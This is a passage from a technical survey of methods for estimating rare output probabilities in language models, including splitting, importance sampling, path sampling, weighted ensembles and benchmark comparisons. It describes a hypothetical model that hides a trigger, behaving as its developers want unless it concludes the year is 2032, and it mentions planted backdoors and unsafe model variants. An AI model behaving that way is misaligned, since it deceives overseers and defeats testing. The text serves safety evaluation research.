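Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied adaptive splitting to neural networks. In their main example, the inputs are all images in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in a given image by at most ε, and the score is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the original class. They present the resulting probability as an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no counterexample exists and does not measure how common counterexamples are.

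The first test of splitting used a small network with six inputs and 500 properties that it should satisfy. Formal verification had shown that the network can violate 172 of them and never violates the other 328. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting, with 10,000 samples, 1,000 steps per copy and a survival rate of 10%, found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The two methods also gave matching probabilities wherever plain sampling was feasible, including on a classifier with about two million weights.

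If the true probability is zero, the scores never reach zero and the basic algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. Stopping this way gives strong statistical evidence, but not proof, that there are no counterexamples, because they could occupy an even smaller region or one that the samples never reached.

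Estimating this probability can also reveal side effects of training. Webb and colleagues further trained a network that recognises handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network became more resistant to changes of 0.2, but after about 20 rounds its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to decline.

### Drawing from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which the event is common, and counts each draw where the event occurs as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original distribution. In the normal example, we can draw from a normal distribution centred on 6, so about half of the draws exceed 6. About 690 draws then give a 10% error.

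A badly chosen q can give a wrong estimate without any visible sign of error. Suppose the event is that the number lies above 6 or below −6. Draws centred on 6 will almost never fall below −6, so the estimate will be half the true value, and repeated runs will give similar estimates.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a test for methods that estimate the probability of rare outputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions of short texts with independent tokens, such as random hexadecimal digits, English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was that a chosen target token got the highest logit. The researchers obtained reference probabilities by plain sampling with 2³² texts (about 4.3 billion),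 and kept up to 256 targets per model and distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,536 times.

Their simplest importance sampler is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It changes the probability of each token x at each position i separately:

q_i(x) ∝ p_i(x) exp(s_i(x)/T)

Here s_i(x) is the average gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much the logit would rise with token x at position i. The temperature T controls how strongly q favours helpful tokens. If a token has probability 0.01 and a score of 3, the other tokens score 0, and T is 1, then the token's new probability is 0.17. Each draw that contains it gets a weight of 0.01/0.17, or about 0.06, for that position. Because the scores and q depend on each other, the program draws 256 batches of 256 texts and updates the scores after each batch.

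ITGIS misses combinations of tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, and all tokens are equally common, then no single token helps more than another on average. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the whole text:

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T)

where M_t(x) is the target's logit. This distribution has no simple formula for each position, so the program reaches it by a random walk through texts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new text by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Any search for failures can become an importance sampler in this way, provided that one can compute the ratio p(x)/q(x).

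### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that do not need to find a text that triggers the event. One, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token on ordinary texts and fits a normal distribution to it. If the margin has an average of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, a margin above zero is at least six standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of about one in a billion. GLD is a simple baseline, and its estimate depends entirely on the shape of the distribution's tail, which ordinary texts barely sample.

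Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It collects the final activations for n = 65,536 ordinary texts and rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It splits each activation into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b gives n² artificial activations, about 4.3 billion, and the estimate is the share of these for which the model would output the target token. For a given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the program can sort the a values and look up how many fall inside instead of checking every pair.

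The chosen direction points from the average activation to the nearest activation that produces the target, so QLD first searches for that nearest switching point. QLD improves most on plain sampling when a and b contribute equally to the event. It then needs about p^(−1/2) samples, or roughly 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If b contributes twice as much as a, it needs about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only a or only b matters, QLD is no better than plain sampling.

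QLD treats a and b as independent, although the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the event requires a and b both to be in their top 1%. Its probability is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, 1 in 100 if the two extremes always coincide, and zero if they never do. With many more samples, QLD improved but levelled off at a worse score than the importance samplers, which suggests that the independence assumption limits it.

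### Comparing the estimates

The score for an estimate q of a true probability p was the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so being wrong by a given factor counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. The importance samplers often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first replaced every estimate x, for every method, with axᶜ + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, with the best constant guess used in place of plain sampling.

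| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers did better than QLD, and GLD hardly improved on a constant estimate. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens. Even the best average loss on the four-layer model, 1.48, is what a method would get if its estimates were all about 4 times too low, or all about 11 times too high. Results also varied widely around the averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on a prompt that pairs letters with words and 2.19 on Spanish tokens.

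Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted curve. Its constants come from targets with known probabilities, which a tester would not have for a real rare event. They replace the Itakura–Saito loss with a family of losses that stay finite at zero:

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

In their notation, q is the true probability and p is the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. They also multiply each result by a power of q so that rare and less rare targets count about equally. When ε is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives a loss of about 3 for a tenfold error in either direction.

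The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite, but its size depends on the choice of ε. This choice therefore strongly affects the scores of methods that often return zero. With α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu use the new loss to test their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies splitting to a model's activations instead of to text, which allows small moves.

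1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary texts and collect the activations just before the final normalisation and the output matrix.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and describe each coordinate by a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal.
3. Start with 2,000 of these activations and score each by the target's margin over the best other token.
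4. Set the next threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, copy the survivors back up to 2,000, and move each copy 900 times.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the survival rates.

Each move adds random noise and a small step along the gradient of the fitted distribution's log-probability, which pushes the sample back towards typical activations. Only the thresholds drive samples towards the event. Each score requires only the last step of the model's computation, so a move takes much less computation than a full run.

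The table gives average losses without any fitted curve, on the models, distributions and range of probabilities that Wu and Hilton used.

| Model | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
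| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The importance samplers fall from first place to last because calibration no longer corrects their estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton's ranking measures how informative the estimates are after calibration, while this one measures the error of the raw estimates. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the published QLD program, which improved its results.

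The ranking of the two activation methods depends on α. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, so it does well when underestimates are penalized heavily. GA-AMLS has less bias, but its errors vary more from target to target. The standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of its error was between 0.7 and 3.1, depending on the setting, so a single estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

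GA-AMLS's lead over QLD depends partly on targets too rare to measure precisely. A target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its reference value has an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets with fewer than 20 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, although it kept its lead when the loss gave extra weight to rare targets.

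GA-AMLS also estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the probability under real texts. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed tail of this distribution, which covers activations that hardly any text produces. On hexadecimal strings, 8% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the standard setting, compared with 92% with a normal distribution, though these percentages come from only 12 targets. Some of the activations that the method reaches may not correspond to any text.

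### Long responses from black-box models

A single token is an artificial event, since anyone worried about one word can filter it out. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to whole responses with RareTrap, a method that needs only the text a model returns. The wasteful outputs they study are responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat the same short sequences almost throughout.

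Since prompts are discrete, RareTrap moves in a continuous space. It draws 200 independent numbers from a normal distribution and uses fixed random matrices to turn them into 40 vectors in the token space of a small open model, the surrogate. It replaces each vector with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. A small change to the 200 numbers changes some of the tokens, so splitting can proceed as before. Each level has 1,000 samples, made up of 100 survivors and 900 new ones. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts trigger the event, RareTrap reports the share that do and stops.

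The table gives some of the results for long responses. The last column lists the response lengths that served as thresholds.

| Model | Surrogate | Estimated probability | Runs | Thresholds (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | itself | 0.545 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 | 637, 1,267, 20,000 |
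| GPT-5.4, highest effort tested | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 1,900 | 3,706, 20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 | 878, 1,719, 8,118, 20,000 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would find about one such response. Splitting with the same number of prompts would have an error of about 17% if all its samples were independent, and somewhat more in practice. In all four settings that Eshra and colleagues tested, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. These tests were at probabilities around one in a thousand, and they make no claim about accuracy at much smaller ones, such as one in a billion.

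RareTrap estimates probabilities over its own prompts, whose 40 tokens need not form a sentence. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a different surrogate changes the distribution of prompts, which changed the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by a factor of almost 60. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't predict how often users will see the failure. In its main tests, RareTrap also leaves out the randomness of the model's own sampling, while other methods hold the prompt fixed and sample its completions.

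### What the score has to do

All splitting methods depend on a score that rises towards the event. Only the order of the scores matters, because the thresholds are percentiles. Replacing the margin g with 1/(1 + exp(−40g)) would leave every threshold at the same inputs, so a sharp border does no harm by itself. However, rounding can make different scores equal. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, so a score computed as one minus the probability of the usual behaviour may be exactly zero for many inputs. Using the margin between logits as the score avoids this.

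Tied scores can make the estimated probability too low, and they are common when the score is a whole number. In one RareTrap run, on Qwen3-14B, the thresholds were 275, 275, 312, 569, 626 and 20,003 tokens. When a threshold repeats, every sample has already reached it, so the true factor is 1, but the program counts it as 0.1 and the estimate becomes ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues published no probability for that run, and they note that ties can bias their method in general.

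Response lengths also jump in their results. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with the Qwen surrogate, fewer than 10% of the second set of samples reached 20,000 tokens, but 93% of the third set did. Once a response fails to stop, it tends to continue until it hits the token limit, and raising the limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens gave a similar estimate, 0.015. Response length was still a usable score because prompts with fairly long answers turned out to be close to prompts with endless ones, which the definition of the score does not guarantee.

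A score can also cause the search to miss part of an event. Suppose an event can be reached by two routes, one of which starts from low-scoring inputs that make up 1 in 100,000 of the distribution. With 8,100 samples, 92% of runs will contain no inputs on that route. Those runs will estimate only the other route's probability, and their estimates will be close to each other. Repeating a run therefore tests the random error but not whether the score has caused the search to miss part of the event.

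The worst case is a behaviour that switches without warning. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on ARC's research, describes a model that privately checks whether it is 2032 yet and behaves exactly as its developers want unless it concludes that it is. If the margin between good and bad behaviour is the same for every input that doesn't lead to that conclusion, all scores tie and splitting does no better than plain sampling. Importance sampling fails too, because the gradient doesn't favour any token. Changing the dates in newspaper articles may not help, since a capable model could detect other inconsistencies. Deliberately planted triggers raise the same difficulty.

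### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling won ARC's comparison, but it has to find inputs that cause the event. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that splitting does too, so ARC kept looking for estimators that don't need a positive example. Wu and Hilton illustrate the limit with SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

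Developers could also use the estimated probability of a bad output in training, by adjusting the model's weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training with an estimator that works from the model's internals could reduce the probability of failures that no search has found.

Hilton explains how this might work for the 2032 model. The tester doesn't know which details would trigger the bad behaviour, so they randomise many of them, such as the president's name, which gives a triggering combination some small probability. Suppose three neurons each detect one detail, and the bad behaviour occurs when all three are active. An estimator that can identify this structure could multiply the three probabilities. If each neuron is active on 1 input in 1,000, independently of the others,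 the answer is one in a billion. A sample of 100,000 inputs would show each neuron active about 100 times, but would almost certainly not include an input that activates all three.

QLD uses only the final activations of ordinary texts, and the bad behaviour may leave no trace in them until all three neurons are active together. GA-AMLS starts from the same kind of activations and has the same weakness. Hilton says that the methods ARC hopes for would use the intermediate layers much more.

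ARC has since turned to theory, starting with simple networks that have random weights. Its working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. Parulekar and Liu cite a 2026 result that such an algorithm can outperform sampling, including on rare events, for wide random networks with normally distributed inputs. Trained networks are harder because training can create dependence between neurons, which a presumption of independence ignores. If the three neurons in Hilton's example always became active together, the true probability would be 1 in 1,000, a million times the estimate.

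## How are rare turns in a model's own output sampled?

A chatbot samples its tokens, so its behaviour can, on rare occasions, switch even when the prompt stays the same. A question that gets a polite answer 999,999 times can get an abusive one the next time. To study such a turn, testers hold the prompt fixed and sample the answers.

### A text as a random path

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole text x after a fixed prompt is a product:

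p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, for example, make a text with probability 0.0036.

A simulated molecule that receives random kicks from its surroundings has the same structure as text sampled from a model. Its trajectory is a chain of small random steps, and the probability of the trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Chemists' methods for sampling rare trajectories require little more than this structure and the ability to restart a path from any point along it. They don't require thermal equilibrium, and they apply exactly to text if we treat the whole text so far as the state of the system.

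The parallel with chemistry fails for the beginning of a path. Molecular motion is reversible, so chemists can regenerate the part of a trajectory before a chosen point as well as the part after it. An ordinary language model can only continue a text, not write a new beginning to fit a given ending.

### Tilting the distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied these methods to a small language model from start to finish. They begin with a score φ(x) for a finished text, such as how hard it is to read, and define a family of distributions that favour extreme scores:

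p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x) / Z(λ)

At λ = 0 the tilted model is the original model, and negative values of λ favour texts with high scores. At λ = −0.1, a text that scores 10 points higher than another becomes e (about 2.7) times more likely relative to it. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the tilt changes the model no more than is needed to shift the average score. Z(λ), the average of e^(−λφ) over ordinary texts from the original model, makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is not known beforehand. MHIS tilts its distribution of prompts in the same way, with −1/T in place of λ.

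If the score follows a standard normal distribution, tilting shifts the curve without changing its shape. A bias of −6 centres it on 6, which is the distribution that made a one-in-a-billion event easy to sample in the earlier example.

### Cutting and regenerating

No one can draw texts from p_λ directly, because the tilt depends on the finished text. Transition path sampling, which chemists developed for trajectories, gets there by repeated small changes:

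1. Let the model write a text.
2. Choose a position at random and discard everything after it.
3. Let the model write a new ending from there.
4. Accept the new text with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ′ − φ))), where φ′ is its score and φ is the old one. Otherwise keep the old text and count it again.
5. Return to step 2.

This is a simplified form of the Metropolis–Hastings rule from the splitting methods. That rule normally requires the probabilities of both texts and the probability of proposing each from the other. Here the model itself writes the new ending, so the ending's probability appears in both the target and the proposal and cancels. If the texts differ in length, one extra factor remains, the old length divided by the new. The tester needs only the texts and their scores, so the method also works through a service that doesn't provide the model's probabilities, as long as users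 can fix the start of an answer.

In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues showed two sampling steps that used a readability score and a bias of about −0.1. The first step started from the text "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scored −3.86. The proposed replacement, "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling.", scored 2.26, so the program accepted it with probability 1. The next proposal changed "dazzling" to "cloudy" and scored 0.91, so its acceptance probability was 0.87. The program drew a random number of 0.94, which was above 0.87, so it rejected the proposal and kept "dazzling".

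The method has trouble changing the start of a text. In a 100-token text, only 5% of cuts alter the fifth token. These cuts discard nearly everything that made the text extreme, so the program usually rejects the result. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, but they haven't tried it.

The program also takes a long time to reach the texts that a strong bias favours if it starts from an ordinary text. It therefore raises the bias in stages and starts each stage from the last text of the one before.

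### Recombining the samples

Each bias gives a distorted sample, and the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), also a chemists' method, combines them into an estimate for the original model. It pools all the texts and gives each one the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k e^(−λ_kφ(x)) / Z(λ_k)]

where α_k is the share of the texts that came from bias λ_k. The probability of an event is the average over the pool of w(x), counting texts outside the event as zero. The unknown Z values must themselves equal weighted averages over the same pool, which gives as many equations as unknowns, and the program solves them together.

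In the normal example, Z(−6) is e¹⁸, about 66 million, which is very hard to estimate from ordinary samples. But if λ goes from 0 to −6 in steps of one, Z grows by factors of 1.6, 4.5, 12, 33, 90 and 245, and samples at each bias are enough to estimate the next factor. As in multilevel splitting, the extreme number is estimated as a product of moderate ones. Neighbouring biases must produce overlapping scores, or the factor between them can't be estimated reliably.

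### Eight million children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million weights trained on simple stories for children. Every text continued the same opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest, for 100 tokens. One score was the text's log-probability. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

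A high value is a mild kind of failure for a model that should write for small children.

They ran ten chains towards high scores and ten towards low scores. Each chain took 40,000 steps at each of ten biases, which makes eight million texts per score. A step regenerates about 50 tokens on average, so the total is about 4 × 10⁸ tokens. For comparison, they used the same number of tokens to sample 4.2 million texts directly from the model.

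The direct sample had few or no texts in the tails of either distribution, while the combined estimate extended many orders of magnitude further. The talk gives probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴. A direct sample of 4.2 million texts with no hits shows only that a probability is below about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

The reliability of the tail estimates depends on whether the chains had settled. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each stage and compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which approaches 1 when the chains agree. They dropped every bias at which the statistic reached 1.1 or more. They then recomputed the estimates from half of each chain. Some tail values changed by nearly their own size, so the researchers regard those values as probably right to within an order of magnitude. Chains can also agree without having settled,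 because they all start from ordinary texts and may all miss the same group of rare ones.

Most hard-to-read texts in the tails were improbable, but one group unexpectedly had high log-probabilities and scores beyond any in the training data. In one, a rhinoceros has a friend named Trurururu, and the syllable "ru" then repeats more than 50 times. Nobody would write this, but once the repetition has begun, the model gives each further "ru" a high probability. Chains with a strong bias often got stuck in such texts, since almost any new ending scored lower.

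Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that nobody has an independent value for these tail probabilities. They ran path sampling on events whose probabilities they could verify, in which a chosen token appears somewhere in the text. The reference value comes from adding up the token's probability at each position until it first appears, then averaging these sums over ordinary texts. This is precise even for very rare tokens, because a text counts towards the average even if the token never appears in it. For example, if the token has a chance of 2 in 100 billion at each of 50 positions, the text contributes 10⁻⁹.

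Path sampling was accurate for moderately frequent tokens but recorded no hits for tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the local moves, which rarely reach isolated groups of successful texts. They also gave path sampling little computation, 1.38 times what one estimate by their own method uses. That method trains on 38,400 texts, whereas the TinyStories run used eight million. The result suggests that path sampling works best when a score rises gradually towards the event. Dorman and colleagues also warn about yes-or-no events and advise biasing on a graded substitute.

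### Steering each word towards the event

Path sampling corrects finished texts, while another approach changes the probability of each next token as the model writes. The best possible change uses the committor ψ, the probability that a text with a given beginning will end in the event. It multiplies each token's probability by the value of ψ after that token, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

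Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.999, and the event follows A half the time and B once in 2,000 times. The products are 0.0005 and 0.0004995, so the guided model should choose A and B about equally often. If it chooses every later token the same way, every text ends in the event, the texts appear in the right proportions, and each has the same weight, 0.0009995, the probability we want. But the method needs ψ, and ψ before the first token is already that probability. Computing it exactly means summing over all continuations, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ of them for ten tokens.

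Twisted sequential Monte Carlo replaces ψ with a trained approximation. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train "twist functions" that estimate the future reward of a partial text. During generation, the program copies promising partial texts and drops others. If the event is rare, there are few successes to train on. Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, published in August 2026, addresses this by training towards texts with progressively higher classifier scores, much as splitting raises its thresholds.

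One can also sample from a different model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes importance sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the model under test. This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer texts, and 500 texts were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues' iterative unalignment adjusts the weights of a copy of the model until the event becomes common, while penalising large departures from the original. Both methods then reweight the samples as usual.

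These corrections become unstable over long texts. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token text changes by a factor of about 14,000.

Iterative unalignment did well in tests where Yang and colleagues could check its estimates against the true probability. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it used on average more than 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including training. On GPT-2, for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates made from 128 texts each were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. In these tests, the method could train on a smooth signal, the token's own probability, but a complex behaviour may not have such a signal.

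### Splitting and merging partial texts

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and only choose which partial texts get more continuations. The idea dates from a 1996 simulation of proteins binding to each other.

Suppose the program starts 100 texts, each with weight 0.01. After a few tokens it pauses and sorts them into two groups, 95 that look ordinary and 5 that look promising. It then replaces each group with 50 copies, drawn from the group's members in proportion to their weights. Each group keeps its total weight, so the ordinary texts now weigh 0.95/50 = 0.019 each and the promising ones 0.05/50 = 0.001. All 100 continue with the model's normal probabilities until the next pause. If three promising texts and no others end in the event, the estimated probability of the event is 0.003.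 Without the copying, the five promising texts, each with the same 6% chance, would have produced no event 73% of the time.

The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, because no step changes a group's total weight, but poor groups make it noisier. Liu and colleagues derive the variance and find that it is small when the texts in a group have similar chances of reaching the event. The ideal variable for sorting is therefore the committor again, but a rough approximation is enough. A classifier's score for the partial text is not very informative in the first few tokens, so they first group the texts by how similar their activations are and switch to the score later.

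In the main test, a small story model continued a harmless opening, and the event was a toxic story. Each run used 14,336 texts.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread of single runs | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Sampling from unsafe versions | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.6 |
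| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.2 |

The last column is the variance of direct sampling with the same number of texts divided by the method's variance. Liu and colleagues report this ratio for their own variants, and the values for the two rival methods come from the same formula. The largest ratio is about two, and its row comes from a larger set of settings. The paper emphasises how close each average is to the reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. But this reference is based on about 13 toxic stories among a million, so it could easily be wrong by 28%, and the differences between the better methods mean little. The clearest benefit is that the method is much better at supplying examples of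 toxic stories, since about 84% of direct samples of this size would contain none.

On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 responses per run, the version that uses activations came closest to the reference in all three categories shown in the main results. These events were not very rare, with rates from 0.25% to 3.8%. For disinformation, which had a rate of 2.6%, the spread between runs was 0.52 percentage points, while direct sampling would have had a spread of 0.50.

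Weighted ensemble sampling has a firmer advantage when testers redefine the event after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the texts they had already sampled. The two competing methods, which had learned to target scores above 5, then gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble variants were off by 1% to 14%. The reference sample included about 300 toxic stories, so the comparison is sound. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to path sampling, but it has less force there because Dorman and colleagues' pool includes texts from the unaltered model and their tilts never rule out any text.

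### Extrapolating from a less cautious model

Logit path extrapolation avoids reweighting altogether. It needs a variant of the model that shows the behaviour often, such as one with weaker safety training, and mixes the two models' logits at every token:

α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits)

The tester measures how often the behaviour occurs at values of α where it is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1, the original model. If the rate is 30% at α = 0.5, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the estimated rate at α = 1 is 3 in a million.

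A test on Qwen 3 4B measured how well the method separates harmful requests that the model answers at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answers. The method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling. This tests how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurate its probabilities are. The straight line is also an empirical finding with no theory behind it.

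The variant may also fail in a different way from the original. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer as a list once in a million times and as a story once in 100,000 times, but the variant only writes lists. Mixing in the variant makes only the lists more common, so the line gives an estimate of about one in a million and misses the more frequent harmful stories.

### An independent comparison

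Most of these results come from the methods' inventors, who each used their own events and budgets. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a common test. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B write 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, and labelled them for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity or a Chinese character. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and could check whether a method's examples resemble those the model had produced by itself.

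Two divergences measure how closely a sampling method's examples match the model's. The forward divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over real examples from the model, where p is an example's probability among the model's examples and q is its probability among the method's. It is large when the method misses kinds of example that the model produces. The reverse divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over the method's examples, and it is large when the method produces texts that the model would hardly ever write. Both are zero for a perfect sampler.

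No method was both faithful and light on computation. Special prompts and steering vectors took little computation but stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. The simplest approach, fine-tuning on real examples found by direct sampling, overtook them after about a million runs. No training method from earlier work, including Zhao and colleagues' twist training, was more efficient. But finding the real examples is the work that such methods are meant to save.

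For profane answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", the fine-tuned model had divergences of 3.1 and 4.3 after 3.7 million runs. The best prompt had divergences of about 25 in both directions, so it made a typical real example about e²⁵ (70 billion) times too unlikely. Steering had divergences of about 50 and produced gibberish with swear words. A high hit rate is therefore poor evidence that a sampler finds the failures users would see. Samplers with lower divergences also gave better probability estimates.

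Larger models and behaviours that need a language model as judge gave no better results. The benchmark does not cover path sampling, weighted ensemble sampling or iterative unalignment. It requires a sampler that can compute its own probability for any text, and weighted ensemble sampling has no formula for this. Xun and colleagues also excluded adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo because it needs a graded score, and they give methods only yes-or-no labels. They argue that most unwanted behaviours either happen or don't. If they are right, methods that need a graded score will be hardest to apply where testers most need them.

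### Why the model turned

A successful run gives the tester the event's probability and a collection of examples, which can help predict the event. Suppose the event has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and repeated tokens appear in 1% of ordinary texts and 60% of texts that show the event. By Bayes' rule, a text with repeated tokens then has a 6 in 10,000 chance of showing the event, 60 times the usual rate. Dorman and colleagues propose using such signs as filters that need little computation, because a program can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing.

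A sign like this is not necessarily a cause. The readability index rises with word length, so a search for high values will find run-on words regardless of why the model writes them. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on simple patterns when the text becomes unfamiliar to it, which is plausible, but they did not test this by changing the model or the text.

Rare turns are partly due to chance, since two texts can be identical up to some token and then differ only because the program drew different random numbers. None of the methods here explains why the model gave the unusual token as much probability as it did. The most suggestive evidence on that question is that grouping partial texts by their activations worked much better than grouping them at random or by score, so the activations must carry some information about the ending before it shows in the text. Liu and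 colleagues used that information only to decide which texts to copy, and did not examine what it consists of.

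## Where along a text or a setting does the output switch?

When a model's answer ends badly, a tester can search the text, from the first token to the last, for the token that decided the ending. The tester can also search the range of a setting, such as the temperature or the size of a task, for the value at which the behaviour switches.

### The committor along a text

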